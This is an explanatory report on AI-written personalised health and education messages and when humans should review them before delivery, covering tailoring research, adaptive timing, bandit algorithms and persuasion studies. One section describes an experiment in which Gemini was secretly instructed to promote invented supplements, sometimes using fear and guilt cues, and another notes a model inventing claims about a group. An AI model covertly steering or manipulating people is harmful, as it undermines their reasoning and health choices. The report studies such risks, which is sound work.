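# Personalised AI-written persuasive messages in health and education: their risks, and when a human should review them before delivery

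## What personalised automated messages are

A personalised automated message is a short text that software tailors to one person's data and sends to that person, usually on a phone. Its content, tone or timing may vary with the recipient. Health apps and clinics use such messages to encourage people to walk, take their medicine or stop smoking. Schools and universities use them to follow up on missing work and keep students enrolled. For most of these systems' history, people wrote every sentence the software could send. Many systems can now generate messages with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to instructions. These messages can reach the recipient before anyone else has read them.

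### One user, three messages

Take an invented user, Maya, whose walking app sets her a goal of 8,000 steps a day. Late one afternoon she has done 3,100. She has rated her mood as tired, and in the comment box she has typed "skipped lunch to stay on track". The app might send her any of these:

- A generic message: "Every step counts. Keep moving today!"
- A message from a bank: "You have 4,900 steps to go. A 30-minute walk this evening could boost your energy and lift your mood."
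- A message written by an LLM: "Tired, and still 3,100 steps in. That takes dedication, Maya! You stuck to your plan at lunch, so finish the day the same way with 20 minutes around the block."

Every user of the app gets the generic message. The software chooses the bank message from a message bank, a fixed set of texts that somebody approved in advance. Its wording follows a template used in the four-week walking study in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), with a slot added for Maya's step count. The message does not refer to anything she typed.

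Only the LLM message uses her note, and it includes praise for missing a meal. Given the same data, the same model might instead have produced a message suggesting that she eat something first and leave the steps for tomorrow. LLMs generate text probabilistically, so identical instructions can produce different texts on different runs (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026, *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions*).

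A school has similar options when a pupil has missed two assignments. It can send a notice that goes to everyone with work outstanding, an approved reminder with the two titles filled in, or an LLM-written text that responds to the pupil's remark about being too far behind to bother. The LLM-written text could suggest a manageable first step, or it could include a careless line that confirms the pupil's fear.

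Designers have a decent reason to want messages to use the typed note. In the walking study, participants wrote a short reflection each day and received one message back, either from a template or from an LLM. Hofer and colleagues interviewed nine of them afterwards. Some had told the app things they would not have told other people, such as the death of a relative, because no person was there to judge. Getting a template in reply felt like being ignored. "I gave this whole message for like nothing," one of them said. The sample was small and mostly university students in their early twenties, but it seems plausible that people who are invited to explain themselves expect their explanation to affect the reply.

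### The basic terms

In the strict sense, a personalised message has content, tone or timing tailored to one person's data, not just to a group's. The greeting "Dear parent of a Year 9 pupil" is not personalised in this sense because it applies to every parent in the group.

Maya's app also has to determine when to send a message. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a programme that sends support when a person's data suggest that they need it and can use it. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani et al., 2018) describes the aim as providing the right type and amount of support at the right time, adapted to the person's changing state. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* distinguishes states of vulnerability or opportunity, in which support could make a difference, from states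 of receptivity, in which the person is able and willing to use it. A low step count at five o'clock may indicate that support could help Maya, but not whether she is free to walk or driving home.

The message encourages Maya through a behaviour change technique, which is one identifiable way of influencing behaviour, such as goal setting, self-monitoring or social comparison. The standard taxonomy lists 93 of them, and the walking study used four. A self-monitoring message might ask Maya to log the minutes she has walked. A gain-framed message might mention the better mood that a walk may bring, and a loss-framed message might mention the poor sleep that may follow from staying on the sofa. A social comparison message might tell her that others in her group are meeting their goals.

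People in this field often call such messages nudges. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely while leaving the others open and about as easy as before. A nudge can be fair or unfair to the recipient, and two other terms are more useful for judging which. Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them relevant facts and reasons to weigh, while manipulation does so by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason about the choice.

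Suppose Maya reads that 20 minutes of walking would add about 2,000 steps. She can check that against her own experience and decide that she is too tired. If she reads instead that everyone else has finished and she is letting the group down, the pressure comes from guilt, one of the recognisable manipulative cues, and the message is also deceitful if the claim about the group is false. Yet a true and relevant report of how the group is doing would count as information, and both messages would be labelled social comparison. A list of approved techniques therefore can't settle whether a given message is manipulative, so a person or an automated system has to check the text itself.

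In pre-delivery review, a person reads each message the model drafts and approves, edits or rejects it before it reaches the recipient. *Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful* (Suffoletto, 2024), a survey of health programmes that run by text message, recommends that a trained member of the research team should review all LLM-written messages and correct the undesirable ones. This takes more work than approving a message bank, which a team does once, before the first user signs up.

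### From tailored print to generated text

Software adapted health advice to individuals, which the older literature calls tailoring, long before it could write the advice itself. Ordinary health brochures gave every reader the same text. *One size does not fit all*, an early paper in favour of tailored print, accepted that such brochures could produce small changes at modest cost, but argued that new technology had made a better approach practical, because a program could collect facts about each reader and return feedback matched to them. Typically, a person filled in a questionnaire, and a computer assembled a letter or booklet from passages that staff had written for the likely answers.

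According to an early review, *How effective is tailored print communication?*, people remembered tailored material better and were more likely to read it and find it relevant. In six of the eight comparisons with similar untailored print, behaviour changed more among people who got the tailored version.

A much larger synthesis, *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007), pooled 57 studies with 58,454 participants and found an average effect of tailoring on health behaviour of r = .074. A correlation (r) of 0 would mean that tailoring had no relation to what people did, and 1 that the two moved together perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that goes with tailoring, which here is about half of one per cent. An effect this small may still be worth having where the material is cheap and the audience large. The effect also varied with the behaviour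 in question, the number of contacts and what the comparison group received, among other things. But the print-era evidence does not support the assumption that a more personal message must be much more effective.

Text-message programmes for health began in the early 2000s. Suffoletto counted the research papers and found that they peaked in 2021, at more than 250 that year. Phones removed the cycle of questionnaires and post, and messages arrived without recipients having to look for them. The text itself changed less. Most programmes used branching rules. For example, a participant reported the number of drinks they had on Saturday, and the software compared it with a threshold and sent the prewritten text for that branch. In some programmes, people personalised the messages instead. In one early programme for smokers, counsellors used a web page to follow each participant's progress and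 adapted the content and timing of the messages.

When messages were prewritten, someone could read them all before launch, and the usual development process made use of this. *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development* (Harrison, 2024) describes the steps. The team studies the problem and the audience, writes messages based on a chosen theory, reviews them for quality and safety, tests them with prospective users, and revises them. The final message bank contains only sentences that have been through this process.

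JITAIs made the timing of messages much more responsive but still drew on a message bank. *The Last JITAI?* (Haag, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes most state-of-the-art systems of the time as choosing from a static list of options, sometimes with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually picks the better ones more often. Users grew tired of getting the same few lines repeatedly. The field was also still young. A scoping review, *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, found 62 JITAIs for adults, 71% of which were aimed at establishing whether the intervention was feasible, acceptable or usable.

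LLMs were first used to write message banks. Harrison used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write a very large one, with 1,150 messages to help people with type 2 diabetes keep taking their medication. The messages drew on 46 behaviour change techniques. Of the 1,150, 1,034 met the length requirement and 928 met the readability standard. The study left the assessment of ethics and safety to later research, but that assessment was feasible because one person, at twenty seconds a message, could read the whole bank in under seven hours.

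Haag and colleagues had the model make both of the decisions that a JITAI has to make. In June 2023 they presented GPT-4 with three invented heart patients, each in five situations, and had it choose whether this was a good moment for a message and, if so, write one. No patient received any of the output. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also analyses the walking study already mentioned, which was a later, live trial. Each day the app collected some ratings and a typed note from every participant, assigned one of five methods at random, and delivered a message. Two of the methods used fixed templates, one for each of the four techniques, so everything they could send would fit on half a page. The other three used GPT-4 Turbo to write the text, and Song and colleagues describe the set of messages it could draw from as infinite.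 Over 28 days participants rated 569 LLM-written messages, each composed for one person on one day.

Nobody can read every possible message in advance any more. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but using a better one does not reduce the number of possible messages.

A team can still approve the model's instructions beforehand. In Hofer and colleagues' walking study, the model was instructed to refer to the user's current situation, match the user's style, avoid assumptions that the data did not support and avoid "any harmful or impolite language". These instructions are sensible, but it is far from clear that they would have stopped the message to Maya, which is polite and concerns her situation. Any harm it does comes from half a sentence about lunch. The team can also review sample messages, though these will cover only the notes that somebody thought to test. Or it can combine the two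 methods, as Suffoletto suggests, by keeping prewritten replies for sensitive topics and using the LLM for the rest. How much this helps depends on how well the system recognises a sensitive topic in a remark about staying on track.

A reviewer needs to read a message bank only once. If the AI writes a new message for each recipient, a reviewer has to read every draft, and the work grows with the number of recipients. For an app that sends 10,000 users one message a day, this would take about 55 hours of reading daily at twenty seconds per message.

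### Messages nobody asked for, and replies

Maya did not ask her app anything, which matters because much of the evidence about LLM-written health messages concerns people who did ask. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, a trial protocol, distinguishes between push and pull interventions. In a push intervention, an algorithm determines when and how to give support. In a pull intervention, the person starts the exchange when they feel they need support. A reminder about missing homework is a push. A patient's question to a clinic about a new tablet starts a pull, as does a pupil's request for help with an essay. The chat-based coach that Shah and colleagues built for people with systemic sclerosis, a chronic autoimmune disease, is also a pull intervention. A user types that she was too exhausted to walk today, the coach replies, and she can answer back.

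Hofer and colleagues place their walking study between the push notification, which takes no input, and the conversation, which goes both ways. Their participants compared it to keeping a diary that responds. Maya's app works in a similar way, but her case still belongs with the system-initiated messages because the app asked for the note, determined when the exchange took place, and would have sent her a message whatever she typed.

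This report uses evidence about replies to judge messages like hers mostly because replies are where people have been reading drafts. Clinics that let an LLM draft answers to patients' questions generally have a clinician look at the draft before it goes out, so researchers can measure which faults the clinician catches and which go through. Programmes that send unprompted encouragement have seldom worked this way. The reviewer's task is also similar in the respects that matter most, since in both cases a busy person reads fluent machine-written text about somebody who is not in the room and has to notice what is wrong or missing.

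The comparison is loose in other respects. When a patient has asked a question, a reviewer can check whether the draft answers it. Maya asked nothing, so a reviewer would have to open her note and decide whether she should be encouraged to walk at all today. She also has less chance to correct a mistake. A patient who gets a puzzling answer can write again, but the app in the walking study gave people no way to ask for clarification, which two of the nine interviewed afterwards had wanted to do. However, replies to patients more often deal with drugs and symptoms, where a single error can be more serious than any in a typical prompt to walk. Findings about replies are therefore a fair guide to how attentively people read LLM drafts, but a poor guide to how often an unprompted message will do harm.

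## How a system chooses and writes a message for one person

An app like Maya's collects data about her, draws conclusions from them and decides whether to send a message. If so, it chooses a technique, produces the text, delivers it and records how she responds. At each step, the designers either decide before launch what will happen or leave the decision to a model. The walking study that Hofer and colleagues and Song and colleagues both analyse illustrates this process well, because it ran five designs side by side and both papers print the full instructions for the LLM.

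### What the system knows

The researchers used a fixed list of inputs. Each day, participants rated their mood, their stress, their confidence that they could be active, and their willingness to exercise with others. They also answered a question about regulatory focus, which is whether a person is more concerned with gaining benefits or avoiding losses, and then typed their note. Other teams add inputs, such as the personality traits in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026).

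The software that chose and wrote the messages did not receive some of these data. According to Song and colleagues, the researchers kept the mood and stress ratings for later analysis. If Maya had taken part, the model would have received her remark about lunch but not her rating of herself as tired.

A system that works only with numbers can put a low confidence score into a formula, but it cannot tell whether the cause is an exam or a sprained ankle. In the LLM designs, the researchers left the interpretation to the model, instructing GPT-4 Turbo to look for the person's mood, preferences, earlier activity, barriers and motivational cues. The list did not include illness, distress or risk. A model that treated "Skipped lunch to stay on track" as a motivational cue would have been following its instructions.

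### Whether to send anything

In a conventional JITAI, the team fixes the decision points, when the software checks whether to send a message, and the rule it applies at each one. For Maya, the rule might be to send a message at five o'clock if she has walked fewer than 4,000 steps and her phone is not moving at driving speed. Each message aims to get her to walk a few more steps in the next half hour, and the team hopes these small increases will add up to a more active life.

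Rules are easy to read and change. However, as Haag and colleagues point out, they multiply quickly as the team adds variables, and somebody has to foresee every combination that matters. Software that learns when to send messages avoids this problem, but it needs a lot of data before it works well, and its badly timed early messages may drive users away.

In the walking study, participants chose the time of day and everyone who completed the questionnaire got a message, so the system did not decide when or whether to send one. None of the five designs could respond to a worrying note by withholding encouragement.

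Haag and colleagues did leave this decision to a model in the 2023 test on three invented heart patients. Ten separate GPT-4 chats, ten laypeople and ten health professionals each responded to the same 15 situations. They either wrote a notification of up to 75 characters and a longer text of 100 to 300 characters, or explained why the moment was not right for a message. Another 27 laypeople and 11 professionals then scored the 450 responses from 1 to 7, at first without knowing who or what had written them.

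GPT-4 scored highest on every scale. Its responses averaged 5.46 for appropriateness, compared with 4.59 for the professionals and 4.58 for the laypeople. For engagement, GPT-4 averaged 6.01, the professionals 4.67 and the laypeople 4.59. The professionals scored barely higher than the laypeople, which suggests that the task made little use of their expertise. Haag and colleagues acknowledge that writing notifications is not normally part of the professionals' job.

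GPT-4's advantage seems to have come more from its wording than from its timing. Its lead over the professionals was smallest for appropriateness, the scale most closely related to deciding whether to send a message. In optional comments, the raters complained about the timing of GPT-4's responses as often as the professionals' (24 times each). Signs of potentially harmful advice were rarer in the comments on GPT-4 (3%) than in those on the professionals (11%), although one GPT-4 message suggested a light walk to a patient recovering from a cold.

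Because no real people received the messages, the study can't show whether sending them would have been safe or would have made anyone walk more. The descriptions of the invented patients were also complete and consistent, unlike the information real users provide. The study matters mainly as an early sign that an LLM could make both decisions plausibly. For settings where a bad message could do more damage, Haag and colleagues suggest having professionals define when the system sends nothing and having the LLM write the messages in all other cases.

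### Choosing a technique with Thompson sampling

The app needs a technique for its message to Maya. The designers could assign one at random, let the LLM pick, or use a bandit algorithm, which in mobile health is often Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each technique's chance of success. To choose a technique, it draws a random value from each distribution and picks the technique with the highest draw. It then updates that technique's distribution based on whether the message worked.

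Suppose Maya's app has three techniques and counts a message as a success if she taps "helpful". A common way to represent each technique's estimated success rate from yes-or-no results like these is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a is one plus the number of successes and b is one plus the number of failures. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it gets narrower as results accumulate. So far, gain-framing has had six successes and four failures, self-monitoring three of each, and social comparison one of each.

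| Technique | Before round 1 | Draw in round 1 | Before round 2 | Draw in round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-framing | Beta(7, 5), mean 0.58 | 0.55 | Beta(7, 5), mean 0.58 | **0.62** | Beta(8, 5), mean 0.62 |
| Self-monitoring | Beta(4, 4), mean 0.50 | 0.47 | Beta(4, 4), mean 0.50 | 0.51 | Beta(4, 4), mean 0.50 |
| Social comparison | Beta(2, 2), mean 0.50 | **0.71** | Beta(2, 3), mean 0.40 | 0.35 | Beta(2, 3), mean 0.40 |

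In round 1, gain-framing has the best record, but social comparison has the highest draw. Social comparison has only two results so far, so its distribution is still wide, and high and low draws are both quite likely. The app therefore sends Maya a comparison with other users. She taps "not helpful", which lowers the mean for social comparison from 0.50 to 0.40. In round 2, gain-framing has the highest draw, so the app sends a message about the benefits of walking. Maya taps "helpful", which raises the mean for gain-framing to 0.62.

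The random draws stop the app from settling too early on whatever happened to work first. They also mean that users sometimes get a technique with a poorer record so that the system can collect more data on it. This hardly matters with mild reminders, but it matters more when a technique can backfire. For example, one competitive participant in the walking study told Hofer and colleagues that comparison with others could be helpful or harmful depending on their mood.

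The study's own bandits used ratings from 1 to 5 instead of successes and failures, and each bandit pooled the ratings of all participants. Song and colleagues give the formula for the rating that the bandit expects from a technique. In words, it is:

expected rating = context score + technique score

The context score depends on the person's confidence, openness to exercising with others and regulatory focus. Its weights are the same for all four techniques, so on any given day it adds the same amount to each prediction and cannot change which one is highest. For example, if the draws give gain-framing a technique score of 2.9 and self-monitoring 2.6, and Maya's answers add 0.4 to each, the predictions are 3.3 and 3.0. If another user's answers subtract 0.5, the predictions are 2.4 and 2.1, and gain-framing is still higher.

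If the software followed the published formula, the bandit learned which techniques participants liked in general and did not fit the technique to the person. To tailor its choices, it would need extra terms that could favour one technique over another for people with low confidence, for example. Song and colleagues looked for such patterns after the trial and found little evidence of them, though a study this size could easily have missed them.

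A bandit's task is harder when an LLM writes the message. In the systems modelled in *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025), the bandit selects a prompt but does not control the text the LLM produces from it. If Maya dislikes a gain-framed message because of its remark about lunch, an ordinary bandit counts this against gain-framing. Brooks and colleagues' method instead represents each delivered text as a short list of numbers describing its features, and learns which features go with good results. Before launch, the team can also run each prompt many times without sending anything, to learn what sort of text it tends to produce. The method outperformed ordinary Thompson sampling in simulations, but Brooks and colleagues did not test it on real users.

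### Writing, delivering and recording

Templates are finished before the first user signs up. In the walking study's LLM designs, the researchers set the instructions and one example message for each technique in advance. The model then chose the length and tone, which parts of the note to address, and what to claim.

Some of the instructions could have worked against Maya. The model had to stay on the subject of physical activity, so telling her to eat something and forget about the walk would arguably have broken the rules. The ban on unsupported assumptions also did not prevent unsupported claims. One of the LLM messages that Song and colleagues reproduce assured a participant that many others in the group were enjoying walking together, although none of the model's inputs contained any information about the group. The researchers' own template for social comparison, which the model was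 given as an example, contained a similar claim.

The message went to the participant once the software had produced it. The published procedure does not include a step where a person reads it first.

The participant then rated the message. The bandits used the rating to update their estimates, and the LLM with history could receive it in a later prompt, along with earlier messages. The LLM used alone started afresh each day and did not use the rating. A rating is a proxy measure, which is easy to record and stands in for the outcome that matters. A system that learns from ratings may get better at producing messages Maya likes without getting her to walk.

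### Five designs in one field study

The 30-day trial that Song and colleagues describe is the four-week walking study plus a day of questionnaires before and after it. The two papers report the same ratings, labelled helpfulness in one and acceptance in the other, so their agreement is not a replication.

Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment. Each day, every design had an equal chance of being chosen, so everyone could experience all five. Participants rated 941 messages, about 62% of the maximum for 54 people over 28 days. The nine interviewees each ranked ten messages they had received, two from each design, and ranked them again after the researchers explained how each design worked.

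| Design | What picks the technique | Who or what writes the text | What it learns from | Mean rating (1–5) | Mean rank before and after the explanation (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | Chance | Psychologists, in advance | Nothing | 2.62 | 7.11, then 6.72 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists, in advance | All participants' ratings | 2.76 | 7.23, then 6.64 |
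| LLM alone | LLM | LLM | Nothing | 3.79 | 3.49, then 4.12 |
| LLM with history | LLM | LLM | The person's earlier messages and ratings | 3.89 | 2.74, then 2.57 |
| Bandit with LLM | Bandit | LLM | All participants' ratings, for the technique only | 3.79 | 3.84, then 4.02 |

The three LLM designs scored about a point higher than the templates. The differences among the three were too small to distinguish from chance, so adding the person's history or a bandit algorithm did not clearly improve on the LLM alone.

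The comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation, so the one-point difference on the five-point scale cannot be attributed to personalisation alone. The LLM messages were much longer than the templates, and Song and colleagues concede that length alone may have made them seem more personal. The templates were also at a disadvantage because they could not respond to the day's note. A longer set of prewritten messages, some for common situations such as exams or tiredness, would have been a fairer comparison.

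When the LLM chose the technique, with or without the history, it picked gain-framing 60–70% of the time. Participants rated gain-framed messages highest, at 3.74 on average, and loss-framed messages lowest, at 2.93, partly because the LLM wrote so many of the gain-framed ones. After adjustment for the design and the participant's state, gain-framing scored 0.23 points above self-monitoring, and loss-framing scored 0.30 points below it.

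Hofer and colleagues attribute the LLM's preference for gain-framing to how the model works and, in the design with history, to a loop that reinforced its early choices. The instructions may also have contributed, because they linked a positive score for regulatory focus with gain-framing. If most participants had positive scores, a model following the instructions would have chosen gain-framing most of the time.

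The bandits spread their choices much more evenly, which Hofer and colleagues consider an advantage. Several participants had enjoyed discovering techniques they would not have chosen for themselves. But the published totals imply that the two bandits together used gain-framing for only about a quarter to a third of their messages, and random choice would give a quarter. The bandits may have been exploring usefully, but each had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from, and it seems at least as likely that they had not learned much.

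Participants changed their rankings slightly after learning how the messages had been made. Messages from the LLM alone fell by 0.63 of a place on average, and those from the bandit with templates rose by about as much, but all three LLM designs still ranked well above the templates. One participant trusted "the learning system" more than "just normal AI". Hofer and colleagues argue that people hold a message to a higher standard once they believe a sophisticated method produced it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because there were only nine participants and rankings varied by about two places or more within each design.

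Haag and colleagues found a hint of something similar. Their professional raters gave GPT-4's responses an average appropriateness score of 5.61 when they did not know the source and 4.44 when they did. There were few ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant.

None of this shows that the messages worked, and neither paper reports how far anyone walked. Twenty-eight people completed matching questionnaires about their motivation before and after the study. The two largest changes were that participants felt less guilty about not exercising but agreed more strongly that exercise was a waste of time. Neither change remained statistically significant after Song and colleagues corrected for testing 24 items, and participants completed the second questionnaire during the final exam period.

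*NudgeRank* (2024) reports behaviour from a much larger deployment. Over 12 weeks, 84,764 users of a health app who received daily personalised nudges averaged 3,088 steps a day, against 2,909 in a matched group who received none. The gain of about 180 steps, a couple of minutes' walking, is modest, but it is a measured difference in behaviour, unlike a helpfulness rating of 3.79. Researchers have also built LLMs into behaviour change apps in other ways, as in *Bloom* (2025).

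### What an overseer can inspect

A clinical lead or someone else responsible for Maya's app may want to know what it might send her, or why it sent a particular message.

When a system picks one of four templates at random, the overseer can read all four before launch. The choice is random, so the overseer has nothing more to learn about why a person received a particular message.

Adding a bandit leaves those texts unchanged and produces a useful record. The overseer can see the current estimate for each technique and notice, for example, that the app has begun to favour loss-framing. Software can also estimate the probability of each choice by repeating the random draws many times and counting how often each option wins, as Brooks and colleagues explain. An analyst can later use these probabilities to separate the effect of a technique from the effect of the system sending it more often.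 The record does not show why people responded well to a technique or whether the system's measure of success is a good one.

When an LLM works alone, the overseer can read the instructions in advance but can see a particular message only once the model has written it. In the walking study, the model also had to name the technique and explain its reasoning in detail. That explanation could help an overseer, but it deserves some suspicion. The instructions list the name of the technique first, the reasoning second and the message third. An LLM produces text in sequence, so if it kept to that order, it named its choice before it wrote any of the reasons. The explanation may still be accurate but, unlike a bandit's probabilities, it is not a record of how the choice was made.

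When the model is given a history, the overseer also needs to know what was in the prompt that day. The two papers on the walking study leave this unclear. Song and colleagues describe a history of the last ten interactions, but the printed instructions provide for up to five previous messages. The instructions also describe these messages in one place as the user's own history and in another as "sent to different users", which may be only a slip in the wording. Faults could also persist from one day to the next. The model was instructed to build on earlier suggestions where possible, so if Monday's message praised Maya for skipping lunch and she rated it highly, Tuesday's might well return to the theme.

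When a bandit chooses the technique and an LLM writes the message, the choice of technique is as easy to inspect as it is with templates. Song and colleagues present this as one of the main advantages of the combination. A simple automatic check can also compare the LLM's stated technique with the one the bandit assigned. But the log for Maya's message might show only that the app chose gain-framing, with a probability of 0.6, because other people had rated it well. Even if the log were correct and the technique suitable, the overseer would have to read the message to find the LLM's praise for skipping lunch.

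## How far such messages change beliefs and behaviour

How people rate a message, whether they believe it and what they do afterwards are separate outcomes, and researchers have mostly measured the first. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 peer-reviewed studies of LLM-based conversational agents. Only three of the studies recorded physical activity objectively. The rest relied mainly on participants' own reports or on expert ratings.

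### Which message people prefer

A typical rating study is the evaluation of MHC-Coach, an LLM that writes short messages encouraging exercise (Mantena, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*). The researchers trained an existing model further on 3,268 messages by human experts. Each message addressed one of five stages of change, from not yet thinking about exercise to keeping up an established habit. They invited 62,616 users of a heart-health app to compare MHC-Coach's messages with human-written ones, and 632 completed the survey.

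When the messages were general, 85.4% of participants preferred MHC-Coach's to the human-written ones. The share was 68.0% when both messages matched the participant's own stage. Two behavioural scientists, who did not know which messages the LLM had written, rated its messages 4.4 out of 5 for perceived effectiveness and the human-written ones 2.8.

MHC-Coach's lead was smaller for the messages matched to a stage, so its appeal may have come more from good writing than from matching the reader's stage. This is only weak evidence, because the two comparisons used different messages. The sample was also skewed, with half of the participants already in the last stage and only 37 in the first, where people most need persuading. The study did not measure whether participants exercised more.

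### Gemini and the invented supplements

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured beliefs and behaviour in the same experiments. They ran nine studies using the LLM Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

In the health studies, each participant chose a topic (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two supplements, both of which the researchers had made up. One was more effective but riskier. The stronger sleep tablet, for instance, worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

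- **Static cards:** the participant read six short reviews, three praising one supplement and three criticising the other.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the participant chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to promote one supplement. The researchers did not ask it to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- **Explicit steering:** the participant chatted with Gemini, which had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

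The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants marked their preference again. They could also ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. People who had started out against the promoted supplement reversed their belief if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who had started out neutral or in favour strengthened it if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end, for example from 60 to 80. The published counts give these percentages:

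| Result in the health studies | Static cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed their belief (of those initially against) | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened their belief (of those initially neutral or in favour) | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Agreed to consult a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper found that explicit steering produced significantly more belief reversals than the cards. Under explicit steering, 271 people reversed their belief and 221 did not (odds of 1.23), compared with 234 and 271 for the cards (odds of 0.86). Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.42. Its 95% confidence interval, from 1.11 to 1.82, excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs significantly less than the cards did, with an odds ratio of 0.73. The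 conditions did not differ significantly on either of the two behavioural tasks.

Despite these results, Gemini may have influenced many participants. The cards were one-sided too, and they were more effective in health than in the other two domains, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. Even under non-explicit steering, four in ten of those initially against the promoted supplement ended up favouring it. The study had no group that saw balanced information or none, so it is unknown how many would have changed their minds anyway.

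Gemini's conversations about health were also unusually poor. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for public policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in health safeguards may have kept it close to the supplied text. In finance, where its conversations did not have this problem, 62% of those initially against the promoted fund reversed their belief under non-explicit steering, compared with 35% of those who saw the cards. More people also staked their bonus on their investment strategy (60% against 52%).

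The null result on behaviour is also weaker than it looks. The odds ratio for giving up money under explicit steering has a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.53, so the true effect could be anything from a slight reduction in the odds to an increase of about half.

The team also had a second LLM count manipulative cues, though only in the public policy chats. It found them in 30.3% of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These counts are rough, because the second LLM did well on clear examples but its accuracy fell to 57% on a set of difficult ones. Although cues appeared more than three times as often under explicit steering, beliefs about public policy did not change significantly more. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, possibly because Gemini used them on people who were already resisting.

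In health, however, explicit steering had a larger effect than non-explicit steering on both measures of belief. An instruction to manipulate can therefore matter a good deal in one domain and very little in another. Someone overseeing Maya's app can't tell whether a message works just by checking it for manipulative cues.

A single session with invented products leaves out much that would matter in Maya's case. Participants had never taken the supplements and had formed their opinions minutes earlier, so those opinions were probably easy to change. People's views of their own exercise or medication are usually older and harder to change. On the other hand, a real app has more information about its user and can message them repeatedly. Over weeks, the user may come to trust it or learn to ignore it, and a one-off chat can't show which. Giving up part of a small bonus is also not much like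 taking a tablet every morning for a year.

Some of these differences would make effects in practice larger than those measured and others would make them smaller, so no simple correction can be applied to the results. In Google DeepMind's own summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The researchers also could not ethically cause real harm, so their results cannot show how often such messages hurt people.

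### The dispute over personalisation

Many designers personalise messages because they expect a message that fits the reader to be more persuasive. Researchers disagree about how much it helps.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) present evidence that personalised AI-written messages are more persuasive. In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants compared the advertisements in each pair and completed a personality questionnaire. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 of a standard deviation further towards the extravert's advertisement. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, while agreeableness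 had no significant effect.

In a repeat with 471 people, the three effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements, or that it had tailored them to different personalities, made no detectable difference. Across all their studies, with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues conclude that personalised messages were more influential than non-personalised ones.

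The main contrary evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 LLMs and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after the conversation, on a 100-point scale. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it, which is fairly close to what Maya's app gets when she types her note. Others had also been trained on personal data such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change of opinion, and no method added more than one point.

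Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The two teams disagree partly because they made different comparisons. In their first studies, Matz and colleagues compared advertisements that matched people's personalities with ones that were a bad fit, such as an advertisement for introverts shown to an extravert. This should produce a bigger difference than comparing a tailored advertisement with a good general one. Those studies also measured which advertisement people preferred, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion.

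*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that tailoring assumes different groups respond differently to the same message, and that earlier research has disputed this. If most people find the same facts convincing, a well-written general message will provide most of the benefit of a tailored one.

Two further studies show how hard it is to tell from ratings whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, with samples of 440 and 804 people, participants found real political advertisements more persuasive when the text matched their own openness to experience. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, compared LLM-written advertisements with human ones. When both were aimed at the reader's personality, participants chose the LLM's 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. When both used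 general principles such as authority or scarcity, participants chose the LLM's 59.1% of the time. The study compared LLMs with human writers, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalisation, but it gives no sign that the LLMs' advantage comes from tailoring.

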